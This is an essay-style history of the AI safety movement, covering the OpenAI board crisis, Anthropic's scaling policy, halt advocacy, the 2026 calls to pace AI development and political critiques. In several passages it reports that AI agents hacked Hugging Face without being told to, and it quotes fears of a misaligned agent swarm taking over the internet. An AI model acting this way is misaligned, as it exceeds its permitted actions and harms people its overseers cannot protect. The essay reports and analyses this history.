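Andreessen argued that AI is mathematics and code, has no wish to kill anyone, and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". However, the usual argument for AI risk requires only that a capable system pursue a goal in ways its makers did not intend. The agents' hack of Hugging Face in 2026 shows that software can take harmful steps nobody ordered, though not that AI could exterminate humanity.

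Andreessen complained that people who predict extinction cannot name an observation that would prove them wrong. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims near-certainty. But researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether models deceive their evaluators. Nobody can prove by experiment that a future superhuman AI will be safe, either.

Andreessen argued that AI regulation would serve AI companies. He compared AI safety to Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers profited from the ban. His bootleggers are executives who want licences that would keep out competitors, and Altman had told senators that he favoured licensing. The comparison shows why legislators should examine such proposals closely, but a rule can benefit a company and still address a real danger. Andreessen's own firm invests in AI companies and later campaigned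 against SB 1047.

**AI will create jobs.** Earlier machines raised productivity, and people found new work. But those machines left many tasks that humans still did better or more cheaply. If AI could do nearly all of them at lower cost, people might still find work, but it wouldn't necessarily pay enough to live on.

**China will win if America slows down.** Andreessen feared that China would use AI for authoritarian control and wanted the West to get ahead. This is a strong objection to a pause in one country, but a weaker one to a verified treaty that includes China. Winning the race also helps only if the winner can control the AI it has built.

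In October 2023 Andreessen declared in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that preventable deaths of this kind were "a form of murder". Delay would lead to some deaths, but it could also lower the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, so a one-year delay that achieved this would be worthwhile even if advanced AI could prevent every death in that year. Andreessen could answer that a delay might not lower the risk at all, but he would need to show that this is so.

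The manifesto also has a section on enemies, which Andreessen wrote were bad ideas, not bad people. He described a long campaign against technology under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". The list included the concerns of both AI safety researchers and AI ethics scholars, who had spent the year attacking each other.

### Politico and the Horizon fellows

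That October, Politico began a series by Brendan Bordelon about effective altruists' influence in Washington. The first article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places AI and biotechnology specialists in government and think tanks for a year or two and pays many of them. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. Bordelon found current and former fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House and Senate committees that handle science and commerce.

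Politico added to the account in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a feature based on interviews that continued into December. Staff whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded worked for all three senators whom Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had chosen to help him with AI. The think tank RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. In February 2024, Politico reported that two safety groups with wealthy donors had also begun lobbying Congress directly.

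The articles implied that this money was distorting policy. Critics told Politico that the fellows drew attention away from bias, privacy and copyright, and that licensing rules would protect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to which the funders had personal and financial ties. One anonymous biosecurity researcher called it "an epic infiltration". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, thought the people warning him about extinction were sincere, but noticed that very few of them asked him to regulate facial recognition.

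Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, told Politico that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or select people for their belief in long-term AI risk, and that fellows held a range of views. Alexander Berger, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said its concern with catastrophes was not "a dismissal of all other research". He added that people had called its pandemic work speculative before COVID. Samuel Hammond, an economist sympathetic to the movement, credited effective altruists with preparing for the issue years before anyone else in Washington.

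Politico had good evidence for the placements and grants but much less for their effects, and it did not identify a bill that a fellow had changed on a funder's instructions. Many of the critics it quoted spoke anonymously because their employers depended on the same funders. This made their claims hard to check but also illustrated the power they were describing. Nancy Connell, who spoke openly, said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers towards catastrophic risks to win Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large biological threats had begun long before the first grant. Politico also reported details that had little to do with policy, such as the fellows' group houses and love lives.

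Outside organisations have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s. Politico also reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies were helping to fund AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Any objection to privately funded staff therefore applies to that programme as well as the one backed by Open Philanthropy. The economist Robin Hanson still had a point that the money for AI policy staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided", because other views of AI had no funder as committed as Open Philanthropy. Later claims about a coordinated network drew on the same grants and placements.

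### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI had an unusual structure in which the board of a non-profit controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity, and investors such as Microsoft had no vote. Three directors left during 2023, and the others did not agree on replacements. That left six members, so four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

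| Director | Main position | Ties to effective altruism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | None as a member | Dismissed, then reinstated |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | None known | Lost his seat, resigned, then returned to the company |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | None known | Voted to dismiss Altman, then asked for his return |
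| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Director of Moskovitz's company Asana | Voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Former trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity | Voted to dismiss Altman and left the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Former employee of Open Philanthropy, which funded her research centre | Voted to dismiss Altman and left the board |

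On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, and gave no examples. Staff and investors demanded an explanation. On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them. The employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board, which at first consisted of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

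The directors' reasons for dismissing Altman came out slowly. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had examined more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI's new leadership had commissioned the review and did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

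Two months later, Toner said on a podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also said that he had tried to remove her from the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He acknowledged that he had relied on second-hand information and that the process had been rushed.

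### The claim of an "EA coup"

Many people in Silicon Valley blamed effective altruism within days. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. Toner and McCauley had ties to the movement, and they cast half the votes. Toner reportedly told executives during the crisis that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend and that Toner had seemed the most favourable to it. These episodes suggest that some directors were willing to sacrifice the business for what they saw as its purpose.

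But the two could not have dismissed Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo. The most detailed case against Altman came from two of his executives, neither of them an effective altruist. Shear, who was worried about AI risk, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. "Coup" is also a poor word for a vote the board had the authority to take. Effective altruism helps explain who was on the board and how much they were prepared to lose, but the evidence suggests that the board dismissed Altman because it distrusted him.

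The affair still damaged the movement, because the directors had used a power that its supporters had long valued and then failed to explain why. Open Philanthropy had obtained a board seat in 2017 to influence OpenAI. Karnofsky gave up that seat in 2021, the year Toner joined. By the end of November 2023, both directors with close ties to the movement had left. Tallinn told Semafor that the crisis "highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended. Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies could not govern themselves and that governments would have to regulate them.

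## 2021–2026: the split between working inside AI companies and demanding a halt

Toner and McCauley had concluded that AI companies could not govern themselves. Many people who shared their fears kept working for those companies, and some had founded one. Others thought nobody should be building the systems those companies were developing. By 2026 this was the deepest disagreement within the AI safety movement, even though people on both sides had read the same essays and often gave similar odds of catastrophe.

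### What the factions want

Many safety researchers want to work inside frontier AI companies, as Amodei, Karnofsky and hundreds of others do at Anthropic. In a passage quoted by the legal-affairs site Lawfare, the company calls its existence "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei dismissed the belief that doom is inevitable as "false and self-fulfilling".

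Other people would rather test and regulate the companies from outside. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures what new models can do. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin called for more journalists, advocates and dissenting employees to hold the companies to account. He thinks this works partly because companies are "scared their staff are going to conclude that they're the bad guys".

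Halt advocates want governments to stop the development of more capable AI everywhere. The best-known advocates are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI. Holly Elmore, a biologist who used to work at Rethink Priorities, founded the American branch of PauseAI. She argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 that the movement relied too heavily on quiet influence and should ask the public to support an indefinite global pause. In March 2026 she spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

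Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that stopping dangerous AI soon is "way, way, way more important" than making sure nobody stops too much of it. She also doubts that a halt would last forever, and compares people who worry that it would to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again.

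A smaller group knows the arguments well and thinks the risk is overstated. In "AI is easy to control" (2023), the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers can inspect and adjust an AI far more thoroughly than anyone can inspect or adjust a human being, and that training passes on human values fairly easily. They put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is not part of the movement, argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, so intelligence is not a single quantity of power, and that such a system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

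In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the most widely read rationalist bloggers, responded to Pinker's claim that nobody can rank AI systems by intelligence. Alexander argued that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that at some point later models will exceed humans in the same sense. He did not address Pinker's point that even a very clever machine might have to wait for the results of experiments. Belrose and Pope's argument bears more directly on the danger because it concerns what AI systems will try to do. The 2026 hack of Hugging Face counts against their claim that AI is "easy" to control, though it is compatible with a low risk of extinction.

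### The case for building it, and the objections

The argument for founding or joining a frontier AI company has three premises: someone will build advanced AI anyway, careful developers at the frontier improve the outcome, and those developers can slow down when they need to.

Amodei has defended the claim that powerful AI is inevitable mainly by pointing to other countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a sizable number of organisations can build powerful AI and that authoritarian states must not get there first. Halt advocates reply that people who believe this help to make it true. Alberto Romero, in *The Singularity Paradox*, described the result as a chain of companies: OpenAI's founders did not want DeepMind to win, Anthropic's did not want OpenAI to win, and xAI's did not want Anthropic to win. The *Economist* leader reprinted by Hindustan Times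 said that effective altruists had probably sped AI up by helping to start more companies. Palladium, a political magazine hostile to the movement, blamed warnings about AI for persuading entrepreneurs that superhuman AI was possible and immensely powerful.

The premise is sound for any single company. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI and Google would still have built large models. But halt advocates want every company to stop at once, and one company's inability to stop the others does not rebut that proposal. Elmore complained that the movement had hardly tried to win public support for a halt before deciding that it was impossible. The premise therefore depends on a political forecast, above all about whether the United States and China could agree.

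Amodei calls the benefit of having careful developers at the front a "race to the top". For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Published safety research can spread in a similar way. He admits that this works best for the leading company and "being ahead also accelerates the field".

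Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI safe, so one built by a careful company would kill everyone just as one built by a careless company would. Elmore objects that safety researchers employed by an AI company make it look respectable and have good reasons not to criticise it. If Yudkowsky is right, the race to the top is useless even if it makes companies more careful. If the safety problem is difficult but solvable, the race could matter a great deal, and Elmore's objection is one drawback to weigh against its benefits.

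The claim that companies can slow down when necessary is the easiest to check. Six months after the 2023 pause letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". Halt advocates expected any company to break its private promises for the same reason.

### Anthropic and its scaling policy

Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic because he feared that OpenAI did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough, according to Lawfare. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, and FTX later invested about $500 million.

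Anthropic showed some restraint at first. It trained an early version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing Claude to the public only in March 2023, after ChatGPT's release had started the race for customers. A year later it released Claude 3 and presented it as better than GPT-4. Several people who had talked to Anthropic's leaders, including Moskovitz, had understood that its releases would not push the frontier forward, though nobody found a public promise to that effect.

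In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic publicly promised that if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause training until they were. The policy sorted AI systems into safety levels, modelled on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It described the capabilities that would trigger each level and the safeguards each level required.

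Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the idea in a post titled "RSPs are pauses done right". He thought more people would support a pause tied to evidence of danger than one that began immediately, and that governments could later turn such policies into law. Simeon Campos, who ran the French non-profit SaferAI, replied that the policy did not define how much risk was acceptable, which is the first step in risk management in other industries. He also objected that the company would be judging itself.

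OpenAI published a framework similar to Anthropic's in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, as the idea of a race to the top would predict. But in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It offered published safety plans and regular risk reports instead.

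The usual defence is that a company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful rivals. That may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The new policy no longer requires a pause in a close race, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. People who joined Anthropic because of the promise had relied on something the company could rewrite by itself.

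Wiblin made a related complaint about a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. Under the draft, he said, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single federal court, proved an imminent risk and showed that nothing milder would work. The order would lapse after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden much of what California, New York and Illinois had enacted. Wiblin does not advocate a halt, so his criticism suggests that disappointment with Anthropic had spread well beyond those who do.

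### The departures from OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a "Superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team.

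Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, had left the month before because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. In June, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

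William Saunders, who had left the same team that February, later wrote about how to tell a justified race from "hubristic self-delusion". He pointed out that Manhattan Project scientists also had plausible arguments for building a terrible weapon to prevent something worse. He therefore wanted people in AI companies to follow principles that would limit the damage if their reasoning was wrong.

These departures show that safety staff can do little if the company's leaders have other priorities, but not where they should work instead. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued his research there. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of AI and now argues for an international slowdown.

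### Mechanize

In April 2025 the researchers Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil moved in the opposite direction. They left Epoch AI, an institute that measures AI progress and had received money from Open Philanthropy, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work in the economy. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies can train their agents.

Many effective altruists were angry because they had seen Epoch as a way to help society prepare for AI, and its former staff were now using what they had learned there to speed AI up. Barnett had already argued on the Forum that delaying AI would lead to the deaths of people whom better medicine could save. In a later essay, "The future of AI is already written", the founders claimed that people have little control over which technologies they develop, so full automation will come whatever any one company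 decides.

Anthropic had used much the same premise to justify building AI carefully, while Mechanize's founders, who thought the danger smaller, used it to justify building AI quickly. The premise alone does not show which approach is right. Halt advocates saw Mechanize as proof that research on AI progress feeds the industry. Three people are weak evidence about a whole field, but funders could no longer assume that everyone who studied AI's dangers would try to reduce them.

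### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the fullest popular statement of the case for a halt. The title summarises their thesis, which they limit to AI made "using anything remotely like current techniques". Engineers today train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well. They don't write its goals, and they can't tell what goals it has acquired. Evolution shaped humans to seek sugar for its energy, and humans then invented sweeteners that provide none. They argue that a superhuman AI would pursue similarly strange substitutes for what its makers intended, and would take the Earth's resources to do it.

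They called for a treaty much like the ban Yudkowsky had proposed in *TIME*. The treaty would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the best 2024 chips without supervision.

Some of the sharpest reviews came from people who also worry about AI takeover. MacAskill was disappointed that the book repeated its authors' old arguments without updating them to reflect recent AI research. He thought it treated any imperfection in an AI's values as catastrophic. He also found the comparison with evolution weak, since developers can test a model in many situations and correct it, which evolution could not do. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, argued in "More Was Possible" that the book's thesis depends on AI leaping suddenly from manageable to all-powerful, an assumption the book hardly defends. If progress is gradual, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Buck Shlegeris,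 who runs Redwood Research, enjoyed most of the book and considers takeover a serious danger, but he was not persuaded that it is nearly certain, partly because people might use weaker AI systems to make stronger ones safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that gradual progress still leaves one dangerous step. People can test their methods only on systems too weak to defeat humanity, and those methods must then work the first time on a system that could. If the methods fail, nobody is left to learn from the mistake. This is a good reason to expect the step to be dangerous, but disaster would be nearly certain only if researchers could learn almost nothing about strong systems from weak ones, and the reviewers had reasonable grounds for doubting that.

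Even a one-in-ten chance of extinction could justify a negotiated halt, so the reviewers' lower odds do not refute the book's policy. For policy, the more important disagreement was over whether governments would ever agree to a halt and what worried people should do in the meantime.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

By summer 2026 some company leaders were asking for measures that mainly outsiders had once sought. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that legislation moved far too slowly for a technology that in four years had come to write most of the code at major AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for dangers such as loss of control, and government power to block models. The same month, Anthropic argued that people should have some way to slow or pause dangerous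 work, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". An early count found 1,171 signatures. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 and noticed Sutskever's name on the letter.

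The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported an early estimate in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind had signed. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz attributed the broad support to the letter's wording. The letter requested preparations, so people could sign without believing it was time to slow down, and it did not mention extinction. Fortune (2026) called it "notably careful and slightly vague". OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

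The signatories also conceded that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also concluded that no single company could risk slowing down by itself. Halt advocates had made this argument for years against the idea that careful companies would stop when necessary.

Amodei went further on 12 September, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet.

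He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits with their governments' help, and that those governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Amodei also argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His point is fair for technical research, but according to the July letter, the world lacked the means to slow AI down, and governments could have worked on those means in 2023 without powerful models to study. The Future of Life Institute had called for some of them in its letter,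 including a regulator and the tracking of computing power.

The other executives mostly agreed. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that "the direction is correct" but the details needed work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not address Amodei's first concern, which was what companies do with their models internally. President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days.

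Readers' interpretations ranged from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock-market listing to a proposal that was nowhere near enough, as Romero put it in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The listing went ahead later in 2026, and Zvi's *AI #195* advertised a protest at the company that day.

### Why halt advocates wanted more

Halt advocates had a stronger proposal to compare it with. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reported that it would also pause the training of any system that used more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process existed, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Epoch estimates that training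 GPT-4 took about twice that many operations, so the pause would cover even new models of that size. Both versions remained in committee after the November elections.

The movement then argued over whether worried people should ask companies to stop without waiting for a treaty. Alexander opposed this strategy in "Against SURA", his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Zvi's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it will probably not happen. He argues that humanity's chances would then depend on how many people at the leading companies take alignment seriously, and that persuading those people to quit would leave the work to others. Zvi replied that resignations accompanied by public warnings obviously have an effect, and that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone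 needs a very good reason.

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a version of the unilateral pause that avoids much of Alexander's objection. Irving has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In his plan, one company stops its research on more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals do not follow. The company would lose some time but keep its people and its ability to compete. He acknowledged that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

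At the end of November Amodei published the second part of his essay, with an outline for legislation. He still called a halt "infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait and delay one large training run by six weeks.

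Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the waiting period and estimated its effects with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks. The delayed training run would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Lifland stressed that these median estimates were very uncertain, and they depend on his group's assumptions about how quickly AI can improve itself.

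Amodei had written in September that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would want American companies to resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

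## 2022–2026: the criticism that the movement misjudges politics

Lifland's plan needs the US government to pause AI research, and even Amodei's milder one needs legislation. Several critics think the people who make such plans don't understand politics well enough to carry them out. Most of these critics share the movement's fears about AI, but they disagree about what the movement is getting wrong.

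### Warnings that start races

The most hostile version came from Palladium in January 2025. The magazine had blamed warnings about superhuman AI for inspiring the founders of AI companies, and it expected governments to react the same way. The essay argued that if safety groups convince Washington that AI will decide humanity's future and is too dangerous for private companies, then rather than stop the research, Washington will pursue it for military purposes, as it has done with other powerful technologies for a century. The essay added that advocates of delay never explain why slower development would lead to wiser decisions.

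The prediction about governments is hard to confirm. The Trump administration committed to winning an AI race in its July 2025 action plan, but its officials were dismissing the warnings of catastrophe at the time, so those warnings are unlikely to have been their reason. ChatGPT's commercial success and competition from China were reason enough. Advocates also explain how delay would help, saying it would give researchers longer to test safety methods on each generation of models. They have a harder time showing that companies and governments would use the extra time well.

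### Influence that looks like a seizure of power

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. It raises large sums, places people in governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems, and prefers to hire those who already share its worries. Ngo thought the community seeks power more than other advocates do because it judges actions by their results, feels that time is short and concentrates on elites, and he did not accuse anyone of selfishness.

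Outsiders cannot see motives, and selfish people also give good reasons for wanting power. People therefore judge a group partly by what its proposals would do to the balance of power, and resist when one side seems to be gaining too much. Ngo saw this resistance in complaints about billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism and accelerationists' defence of open-source AI. He expected the struggle to get harder as AI became more valuable and more skilled politicians joined in. He advised the community to inform the public, support safeguards against concentrated power, and care more about whether officials are competent than about whether they already fear AI.

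Ngo's theory fits the reaction to the Horizon fellows, whose critics objected more to their number and funding than to anything they had done. But it is difficult to test, because any group that achieves something gains power and enemies. Some readers objected that OpenAI was seeking far more power than its critics and would benefit if those critics stepped back. Ngo had written that people already took the companies' ambitions for granted. After leaving OpenAI, he turned his attention to the companies, and he now thinks the main lesson of the past decade is how they "so heavily captured" AI safety.

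A later reviewer of his 2024 post thought it underestimated American partisanship. The reviewer argued that in a two-party system, any issue voters care about will divide the parties, however modestly its advocates behave. In the reviewer's view, advocates can avoid making enemies only by staying obscure, which makes it hard to pass laws.

### Experts without voters

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, blamed a lack of political leverage. His *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, published in February 2025, attributed the successes of 2023 to good timing. Politicians knew they were ignorant about AI, and safety advocates were among the few people who could explain it. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met several of them, then founded an AI safety institute and hosted an international summit. By 2025 politicians had opinions of their own, and their aides could easily find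 out which side an expert had taken in earlier fights.

Leicht thought safety advocates lacked the usual ways of making politicians act. Voters tell pollsters that they favour regulating AI, but few rank it among their top issues. Republicans associated AI safety with the Biden administration and punished it for that, while Democrats did not care enough to defend it. The third way, a quiet bipartisan deal, works best for policies with few drawbacks, and slowing a strategic industry would have major ones. He traced the lack of public support to effective altruism's early decision to be an elite movement.

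He also warned against renaming AI safety "AI security" without changing what the movement asked for, since politicians would notice. He advised against pursuing easy victories in state legislatures and alliances with opponents of data centres, because the movement would get the blame for its allies' worst ideas.

### Few friends on the right

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, effective altruist and conservative, thinks the movement has driven away people it needs. Replying to his Effective Altruism Forum post *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)* (2026), another member described Trump's movement as the antithesis of everything effective altruism stands for. Miller called this "outrageously partisan" and an example of why so many conservatives feel unwelcome. He believes members get their picture of Trump's supporters from left-leaning news, while conservative commentators who know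 little about effective altruism accept what its enemies tell them. He recommended explaining effective altruism to the more open-minded of these commentators.

The EA Survey includes so few conservatives that most members probably have no conservative friends to consult. But part of the disagreement is about values. Effective altruists want people to care more about foreigners and animals, which conflicts with putting Americans first, and better manners will not remove that conflict. Conservatives can still worry about AI without accepting the rest of the philosophy, and Miller made the case for that concern to them at the National Conservatism Conference in 2025.

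### The mistakes that insiders named

In 2024 Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked them, among other things, whether the community had made any big mistakes (*Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024).

| Mistake | Experts who named it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract arguments and too little on evidence | 9 |
| Insularity, for example towards academia and AI ethics | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
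| Helping to bring the leading AI companies into existence | 5 |
| Deferring to a few prominent thinkers | 4 |
| Being too close to the AI companies | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause | 3 |
| Neglecting public outreach and government policy | 3 |

These numbers are minimums because McLean did not raise every subject with everyone. He also chose the 17 people himself, so they cannot represent the field. Among those who named the last mistake, Jamie Bernardi blamed rationalists' distrust of governments. Holly Elmore of PauseAI suspected that people preferred technical solutions because they enjoyed technical work.

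A reader replying to *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* defended the early neglect of politics, arguing that the first rationalists had so little political talent that they would probably have failed or done harm, and that the right time to start was when people with more talent arrived. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* noticed that the complaints seemed to come from two camps. One wanted the community to be less theoretical, less extreme and less keen on a pause. The other wanted it to be more independent of AI companies and more active in policy, so following either camp's advice would confirm the other's criticism.

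### Carrick Flynn's primary

Flynn had worked on AI policy at Oxford and Georgetown. In 2022 he sought the Democratic nomination for a new congressional district in Oregon, where he had grown up, and campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. A super PAC (a committee that can spend without limit but cannot coordinate with the candidate) spent more than $10 million supporting him. Nearly all its money came from Bankman-Fried. Effective altruists also donated to his campaign, and some travelled to Oregon to knock on doors.

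Few local people had heard of Flynn before his heavy advertising began. House Majority PAC, the House Democrats' main super PAC, then added about $1 million in support of him, although the party usually stays out of such contests. Six of his rivals jointly condemned the decision. Bankman-Fried gave House Majority PAC $6 million that spring. Flynn said he had never met Bankman-Fried, but reporters still asked what a cryptocurrency billionaire wanted from an Oregon congressman.

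Andrea Salinas, a state legislator with union support, won with about 37% of the vote. Flynn came second with about 18%, or roughly 13,000 votes, so the first super PAC alone had spent more than $750 per vote he received. In *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* (2025), Brennan suggests that the outside money may have hurt Flynn by making him look like a "crypto candidate" whom Bankman-Fried was forcing on the district.

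That is the resistance Ngo described, and it came from Democrats, so Miller's explanation does not apply. But the result does not prove that the money lost Flynn votes. He was an unknown candidate in a field of nine and would probably have finished lower without it, and the same super PAC backed several candidates elsewhere who won. Salinas had years of local work and allies in the district, and the $10 million spent on Flynn did not make up for that advantage.

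### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply, and the bill would have legally protected employees who reported problems.

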